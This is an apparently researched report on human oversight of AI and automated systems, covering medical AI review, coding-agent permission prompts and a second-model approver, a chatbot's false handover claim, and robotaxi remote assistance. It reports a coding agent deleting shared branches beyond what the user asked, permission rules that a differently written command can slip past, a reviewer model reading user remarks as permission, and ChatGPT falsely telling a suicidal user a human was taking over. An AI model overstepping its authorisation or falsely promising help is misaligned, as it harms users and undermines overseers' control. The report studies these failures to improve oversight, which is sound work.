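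On 20 April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

### Is the doctor still the stronger judge?

All these arrangements treat the doctor as the safeguard, which makes sense only if the doctor is more likely than the AI to be right about the cases it refers. A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 casts doubt on that assumption for diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes how the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

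| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the very hard cases. In practice, though, a generalist would often refer such a patient to a specialist, so a 36 per cent score doesn't show how well a hospital would do. The 33-point gap on the emergency cases is harder to dismiss, because those cases are closer to ordinary work.

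These are averages over all the cases. The study did not test how accurate the physicians were on the cases where the AI was unsure, which we would need to know to decide whether to hand those cases over. Suppose the AI is sure about 80 of 100 very hard cases and gets 75 of them right, and is unsure about the other 20 and gets 8 right. Its total is 83, as in the study. The physicians get 36 of the 100 right, but we don't know how many of those are among the 20 uncertain cases. Handing over the 20 cases raises the total to 87 if the physicians get 12 of them right, but lowers it to 78 if they get only 3 right.

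In the mammography results, radiologists also struggled with the scans that were hard for the AI, which gives some reason to expect the worse outcome. But radiologists can be less accurate than usual on those scans and still be more accurate than the AI, and CoDoC's gains came from finding the cases where clinicians did better than the AI.

Like the shop's supervisor, a doctor may also find out something the AI never knew, for example by examining the patient. But the reviewing doctors in the AMIE study mostly worked from the AI's transcript and notes. In interviews afterwards, they said the process gave them too little flexibility to contact the patient directly or escalate the patient's care.

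## Usage records and complaints: software agents and chat services

A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the company that makes it can log every answer. These logs cover far more decisions than any clinical study, but they record only what people clicked. Outsiders can't see the logs of a public chat service, so they learn about its failures one at a time, from complaints and lawsuits.

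### What an approval allows

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, the usual starting mode until August 2026, it reads and searches files without asking. It needs approval to edit a file or run most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the approval prompt for running a project's tests shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and up to four possible answers.

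| Answer | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs once. |
| Yes, and don't ask again | The command runs, and so will any later command in the project that starts with `npm test`, including in future sessions. |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs, and a second model reviews later actions in the user's place. |
| No | The command doesn't run. If the user types a reason, the agent receives it and carries on; otherwise it stops. |

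For file edits, the "don't ask again" answer lasts only until the session ends.

The user approves the text of a command, which may reveal little about its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out old build files and then rebuilds a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" means. In one project the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another the same command deletes the source code and its whole history.

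*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't tell them enough to judge the action. (Some reports involved both.)

### Acting without asking

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve.

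The agent failed at the first of the six steps because it did not detect that the request could mean two things. A permission prompt might not have helped much, since it would have shown a deletion command to someone who had just asked for a deletion.

Telling an agent to ask first is also unreliable. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the director at Meta whose agent deleted her email had instructed it to "confirm before acting". Such an instruction influences what a model tries to do, but the model can still ignore it. Claude Code checks commands against permission rules that the model can't override, but the rules match only the usual ways of writing a command, so a command that calls the same program in a different way can get past them.

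### What the logs show

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 and a user who never reads the prompts will approve all 100, so their logs will look almost the same. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous and whether the user approved them.

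The log also can't show whether the user thought about a request. Response time isn't reliable evidence of this, because a user who has been following the work closely may approve quickly, and a delay may only mean that the user was away.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

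This is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action. Also, only people who liked the tool enough to keep using it reach 750 sessions. Most interruptions were not made to prevent harm. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who watches closely enough to correct a design may still be too slow to stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

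The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. When it stopped, the reasons included:

- offering a choice between approaches (35 per cent)
- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent)
- requesting missing passwords or access (12 per cent)
- getting approval before an action (11 per cent)

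The model asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But the records don't show whether those questions were necessary, or how often the model should have asked and didn't. Benchmarks that deliberately leave out information can measure both. The records end in early 2026, and Claude itself classified the sessions.

### Do frequent prompts teach people to click?

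The argument against frequent prompts is that most concern harmless actions, so people learn that "yes" is the right answer and stop reading. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skim them, and 21 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a smaller group, in which only 3 of 16 people read prompts carefully and 13 had used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

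People tend to overstate their own diligence, so testing what they do is more informative than asking them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Anthropic also gave these commands to the model that reviews actions in auto mode.

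| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the model caught 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits the argument, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31 per cent of practitioners said they take more care at work than on personal projects.

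Yan found much better results with people who had no software background. In a simulated day, an assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the participant's assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of those seven. Only 21 per cent approved a public post saying the user was travelling, but 88 per cent approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even though they hadn't asked for it.

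The two studies used different people and different actions, so the gap between 14 and 60 per cent has no single explanation. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any money or recipient involved, and nobody saw more than 18. Prompts may work fairly well when they are few and easy to understand.

### Asking less often

The simplest way to reduce permission prompts is to let the user approve a whole class of commands for good. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that each such approval permanently widens what the agent may do. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written such a rule. Many rules, for example, allowed any command that starts with `python`, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off altogether.

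Yan tested a more careful version, in which participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but about 60 per cent of the out-of-scope actions went ahead, compared with 40 per cent when people had to review every action. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the standing-rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The experiment doesn't explain why they were more lenient, though having set the rules may have made them feel protected.

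A sandbox relies less on the user's attention. It stops the agent's commands from reaching the rest of the computer or unapproved websites, so most actions inside it need no approval. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use. The agent can still damage files inside the sandbox, and somebody has to grant access for each task that needs something outside it.

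Another approach is to rank actions by how easily the user could undo them. When Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. An agent that checked with the user only before those would do so once every 125 actions on average. But irreversible actions are hard to recognise in advance, since a harmless-looking command can delete a project's history.

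Wu and colleagues address this by running the command before deciding whether to keep its result. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with no network access, and records which files changed and whether the command read any passwords or tried to connect to the internet. A second model compares this record with the user's request. It then keeps the result, or restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

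In tests where a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 per cent with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1 per cent of matching tasks in which the tool was safe. On a broader test that included leaked passwords and weakened security settings, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 14.8 per cent with the others. The method works because a computer can restore files. It can't take back an email or a bank transfer, so the online shop could not try out a refund this way.

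### A second model as the approver

In auto mode, Claude Code sends risky kinds of action to another model for review instead of to the user. File reads and edits within the project skip this review. Other actions get a quick check that favors blocking when in doubt, and any it flags get a slower check with written reasoning. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so these can't lead it into a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

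Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of the dangerous ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed change does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

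Evidence from real sessions also favours auto mode, but it is less conclusive because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that it let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

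Most users will therefore see fewer prompts, and those they see should matter more. It is unclear whether they will read them. In the tester study, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed, but they had been clicking through routine prompts all session. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one, since they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design.

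### A chatbot that promises a person

If the reviewing model keeps blocking Claude Code when nobody is available to answer, the program shuts the agent down. This may be inconvenient, but it doesn't mislead anyone. A chat service can mislead users by telling them that a person is coming when none is, which is worse than failing to reach one.

In November 2025, CNN published *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, a report by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera on Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas who died by suicide in July 2025. They reviewed nearly 70 pages of his exchanges with ChatGPT from his last hours, and excerpts from thousands more. Early in July, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT wrote, "i'm letting a human take over from here", said this person was trained to support him, and told him to hang tight. When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied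 that it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became serious.

On the night he died, he had been talking with ChatGPT for more than four hours when it again wrote that a human would take over. According to his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the service does not appear to have a feature for this. The suit also says that ChatGPT did not give him a crisis line number that night until he had repeated his farewell message. One of the family's lawyers said it was unclear whether he called, but thought it highly unlikely given the time.

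A false handover can do more harm than no handover, because people who believe help is coming have less reason to look elsewhere. It can also be hard to find in a company's records. *SCOPE* counts a statement that a human will be in touch as a transfer, so a check of the wording alone could accept ChatGPT's message as a real one. To detect a false handover, a company has to match each promise of human help with a record of a person joining the conversation.

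The messages are in the logs that CNN reviewed. What caused his death is in dispute. His parents allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT more humanlike without adequate safeguards, and that it deepened their son's isolation and goaded him into suicide. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. It said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to better recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, and had expanded access to crisis lines. The statements quoted by Kuznia and colleagues don't address the promise of a human. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the family, reports in *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that the suit is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California state court.

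The parents want the court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide or self-harm, and notify an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Ending the conversation would stop the chatbot from doing further harm, but by itself it would leave the user alone. Notifying a contact would involve a person who might reach the user in time, but it would require a reliable way to tell who is in danger. Because real emergencies are rare, most alarms could be false, and each false alarm would disclose a private conversation to a relative or friend.

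## Robotaxi investigations: remote helpers and a wrong answer

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, can contact a person within seconds. US accident investigators have described a case in which a robotaxi sent a remote helper a sensible question at the right time, got the wrong answer and acted on it.

### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes and accelerates. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) makes this distinction for Aurora's driverless trucks. A helper can tell the truck how to interpret an unusual road closure, for example, but the truck stays in control and acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

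Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its own procedure in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on alone.
2. The question goes to a free helper who has passed a test on that type of request.
3. The helper answers. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others ask for a path around an obstacle.
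4. While it waits, the car keeps making its own decisions. Waymo says the car settles the vast majority of its questions before an answer arrives.
5. The car uses the advice or rejects it, and the helper takes a question from another car.

Waymo's helpers do not watch particular cars and look for trouble, so they can help only if a car asks.

Companies show their helpers different things. According to their letters to Markey, Zoox shows helpers what the vehicle sees and hears and what it plans to do, while Motional gives them the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin. Vehicles also ask for help in different ways. A Motional vehicle stops and sends a proposed plan, which the helper can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. This is quick, but it may lead helpers to approve bad plans. In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and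 colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer were more likely to repeat its mistakes.

Some companies also allow limited remote driving. As a last resort, Tesla's helpers can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

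Remote helpers are too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo doesn't use them for that. In January 2026, one of its cars in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, says a helper in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

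### Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one helper for every 43 vehicles.

The company did not say how often its cars ask for help, but its figures set an upper limit. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 106 seconds of a helper's time for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. If an average question takes ten seconds to answer, the limit is about ten answers per ride. The true number could be far lower, since helpers may spend much of their shift waiting. An average is also a poor guide to a bad hour, when many cars need help at once.

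The median one-way delay between car and helper was about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's US centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 35 mph travels 1.6 metres in the extra tenth of a second. That would matter a great deal if the helper were steering, but it matters much less when the helper is answering a question, because reading the question and choosing a reply takes seconds.

### What seven companies told a senator

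Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote helpers. His office published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines the delays in that report with information from the companies' letters.

| Company | Where the helpers work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | What its letter says about unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
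| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | The truck would not accept it |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 (500 at worst) | The vehicle can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | The vehicle will not carry it out |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | The vehicle is designed to override it |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | No explicit promise |
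| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 (US), 250 (abroad) | The car is designed to refuse unsafe paths |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | The vehicle would not act on it |

The report's first finding is that no company would say how often its helpers intervene. In their letters, May Mobility and Waymo called the figure confidential, Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, and Tesla skipped the question. Motional came closest to an answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now, but it did not give the total.

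Waymo objects that a raw count would mislead because its cars ask for help even when they could manage alone. It made a similar point about stopped cars in a filing with California's utilities regulator, arguing that nobody can be certain the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. This is a fair objection to publishing the count by itself. But Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would have partly answered the objection, and no company gave it either.

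Several companies design their vehicles to pull over if they lose contact with remote helpers. Markey's office argues that this shows the vehicles depend on the helpers, while the companies present it as evidence of independence. Both are partly right, because a vehicle that can always stop safely doesn't need a helper to avoid a crash but may need one to finish the trip. The companies' argument is weaker where there is no safe place to stop.

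The report is less convincing on delay. It warns that every millisecond may count when a vehicle in danger needs guidance, and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines, and no other company in the inquiry uses helpers abroad. The helpers in the Philippines hold a local driving licence, but the report objects that they have not passed a US driving test. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules of the places they serve and keeps the most complex jobs for a team in the United States.

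The report also says that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Six of the letters say so in some form. Tesla's describes limits on speed and checks on the connection before a car accepts a command, but it doesn't say that the car would reject bad advice. (Tesla may have said so elsewhere, since Markey's staff also sent the companies follow-up questions.)

### The school bus in Austin

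The report's main evidence against that claim is an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. Nothing divided the two directions of traffic, and Texas law required drivers to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

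An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

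The car got the first four of the six steps in the refund example right. It detected that it was unsure, contacted someone, asked a relevant question and waited where it was safe. The process failed when the car received a wrong answer and resumed driving.

The helper was in Michigan, so the case doesn't support the view that helpers in the Philippines are less safe, though it doesn't show that they are equally safe either. Markey's office says the incident raises questions about whether the helper had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. A delay of 150 milliseconds is an unlikely explanation, since the car had already stopped for the bus when it asked. The NTSB has not said what picture the helper saw or why they answered "No".

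The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Koopman also notes that the NTSB can make recommendations but can't enforce them.

Waymo's letter to Markey is dated five weeks after the incident. In one question, Markey had asked about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined to give incident-level details, saying they were confidential.

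### What "No" left out

The car's question combined two questions, whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that it was some other kind of bus, or that it was a school bus with its lights off. A helper who couldn't see the lights clearly might also have chosen "No" if the screen had no option for that, though the NTSB does not list the available answers. Two separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option, would have distinguished these cases.

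The helper also couldn't tell from the question what the car would do next. A helper who reads "May I drive past this bus?" knows that a wrong "yes" could endanger a child. The actual question was about a fact, and the car could have sent it only to check its own labels. Waymo assesses its helpers on both speed and accuracy. Time pressure could encourage hasty answers, though nothing published shows that it did in Austin.

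The wrong "No" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus. That was a much worse mistake than a wrong "Yes", which would have kept the car waiting until the bus moved. If a wrong "No" is 1,000 times as bad, the car should go only when it is about 99.9 per cent certain that the signals are off.

One person's answer rarely provides that much certainty. Suppose Waymo's cars send helpers this question 1,000 times, the signals are on in 900 of those cases, and helpers are right 98 per cent of the time. They will wrongly answer "No" in 18 of the 900 cases, and rightly answer "No" in 98 of the other 100. The signals are therefore on in 18 of the 116 cases where the answer is "No", or about 16 per cent. If the signals were on in only half of the 1,000 cases, the figure would be 2 per cent, which is still 20 times too high.

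A remote helper sees the bus through the car's own cameras, so glare that hides the red lights can mislead both the helper and the car's software. If the software has already rated "No" as the more likely answer, it should not treat a helper's "No" as proof.

Waymo could require a second helper to confirm every "No" to this question. If the two helpers' mistakes were independent, the 18 wrong answers would fall to fewer than one. Giving the second helper another camera angle or a few more seconds of video could make their mistakes more independent. The car, which has already stopped, would have to wait a little longer.

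### Why the car did not reject the answer

Waymo says its cars can reject a helper's advice, but this car accepted a wrong answer. Nobody has published an explanation, though the companies' descriptions of the safeguard suggest one.

Their examples involve physical hazards on a proposed path. Motional says its vehicle won't proceed if it detects an object in the way. Waymo links to a video in which a car waits for a cyclist before taking a path a helper suggested. If the road past the bus was clear, such a check would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might step into the road, and the only signs of that danger were the lights and stop arms the car had asked about.

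Waymo also says that a car keeps checking advice in case its surroundings change. In Austin the stop arms stayed out, so the car had no change to detect.

A car that asks for help because it is unsure may have little to check the answer against. But the Austin car did have some evidence, since it had stopped for the bus on its own. A stricter rule could have used that evidence by requiring a car that has stopped for a school bus to stay until it sees the arms fold in or the bus drive away, whatever a helper says.

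Four vehicles had already passed the bus when the helper replied, which may have made the wrong answer look more plausible. Those drivers were breaking the law too, but someone watching them might reasonably infer that the signals were off.

### The same behaviour from a different cause

Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before, for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a fault in software Waymo released in August 2025. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and finished installing a correction on 17 November.

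The Austin incident happened eight weeks later. To the children at the bus stop, it would have looked like the earlier software fault, but the cause was a remote helper's wrong answer, which correcting the software could not prevent.

NHTSA is now investigating whether the correction worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency counted happened after the correction was in place. The agency has not said how many of those involved a helper, so it is unclear whether Waymo needs to change how its cars ask for help and how its staff answer, or whether the problem is still mainly in the software.

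Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations depend on somebody recording the offence. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

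### Cars that may never have asked

The car in Austin detected that it needed help. It is unclear whether the cars that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways also did.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the restriction on 11 November 2026. A few days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Similar incidents had happened before, and Waymo's recall documents list eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

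The other incident behind the order involved a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back so that crews can work on the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to pass the police cars and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo said it was also restricting freeway driving elsewhere while it evaluated its performance. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, which are staying off freeways for now. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

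Neither KQED's report of the state's reasons nor Claims Journal's account of the recall mentions a request for remote help. The cars may have sent a request and received bad advice, sent one too late, or never sent one.

The best clue is an earlier recall over Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another of Waymo's filings, says the cars failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In Phoenix, they drove past ramp closure signs.

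A car that doesn't recognise a closure registers no uncertainty about it, so nothing prompts it to request help. If it detects the closure but gives another hazard priority, it may or may not request help. The changes that followed included more remote assistance for cars that had already entered a construction zone, which suggests that helpers previously had a limited role there. But the filing doesn't state that none of the cars requested help, and it covers the spring incidents, not the November ones, which happened after Waymo had changed the software and may have had a different cause.

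If the cars did fail to recognise the closures, better questions and more careful helpers would not have prevented the incidents. An up-to-date list of closures would help with planned roadworks, but a traffic break would not be on it. The car has to work out for itself what the police are doing, or at least detect that it can't.

Even a car that detects its own uncertainty has less time to get help on a freeway. At 65 mph, it travels about 145 metres in the five seconds a helper might take to reply. To wait safely, it has to slow down first, without surprising the drivers behind it.

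On the day it filed the freeway recall, Waymo also filed a recall for intersections where a person directs traffic. That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car needed to retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

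A car could treat any order to stop as still in force until it sees the order end. That rule would have kept the car in Austin behind the stop arms, and it might help at these intersections. But a car that missed the signal ending the order could stay stopped in traffic long after the road was clear.

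## The San Francisco blackout: when many vehicles ask at once

The helper in Austin gave one car a wrong answer. Three weeks earlier, on 20 December 2025, so many Waymo cars in San Francisco sent requests for help with dark traffic lights that the answers came late.

### From noon to the shutdown

A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of the city. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described what its cars did.

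| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights go dark. For several hours Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot, because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote assistance rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down. |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up parking and recalling its cars. |
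| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off. |

(The sun sets at about 5 p.m. in San Francisco in late December. The filing doesn't say whether darkness made the cars less certain.)

Waymo had about five hours between the first traffic lights going dark and the surge in requests. City supervisors questioned the company about this delay at a hearing in March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said it had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had also been too optimistic.

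Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement the company published three days later. The filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, but even if all of them had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. The evening was presumably much worse than the afternoon.

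Some reports counted each of these stops as a separate car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 Waymo cars were in the area at any point during those hours, and they averaged about two long stops each. Waymo at first refused to tell regulators how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It disclosed the number of stops three weeks later.

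After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car manually, though some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

SFCTA says at least three stopped cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that responders had to move many of the stalled cars themselves, though Waymo's filing lists only two such cases.

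### Waiting for permission to cross

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to cross. A car can carry on without an answer to most questions, but according to the filing, it waits until a helper has dealt with this one.

Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. The formula for the escalation threshold explains why they worked less well in a large outage, when cars waited longer for each answer.

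Suppose that crossing wrongly is 10,000 times as bad as waiting ten seconds, and that helpers are always right. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car should ask unless it is at least 99.99 per cent sure that crossing is safe. If an answer takes 14 minutes, the wait is 84 times as bad and the threshold falls to about 99.2 per cent. A car that is 99.5 per cent sure should ask on a quiet day but cross without help when the queue for answers is long. Including the delay to drivers stuck behind the car lowers the threshold further.

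Koopman, the self-driving safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The filing suggests both contributed. Waymo had too few helpers for the number of requests, and its software kept cars waiting for confirmation when few helpers were free.

### How the queue grows

As an illustration, suppose 70 helpers serve 3,000 cars, each car sends about one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes about 25 hours of work every hour, which keeps about 25 of the helpers busy.

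Then a blackout affects 800 of the cars. After each answer, an affected car drives for 5 minutes, reaches another dark light and asks again. The other 2,200 cars behave as before. Let t be the number of minutes between a car's question and the end of the helper's answer, and s the number of minutes a helper spends on each question. A car doesn't ask again while it is waiting, so an affected car asks once every 5 + t minutes and any other car once every 60 + t minutes. The queue stops growing when cars ask questions exactly as fast as helpers answer them:

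800/(5 + t) + 2,200/(60 + t) = 70/s

With 30-second answers (s = 0.5), the helpers answer 140 questions a minute, and t is about 2.6 minutes. The car spends about 2 of those minutes waiting for a free helper. Each affected car is stopped for 2.6 minutes out of every 7.6, so about 275 of the 800 are stopped at any moment.

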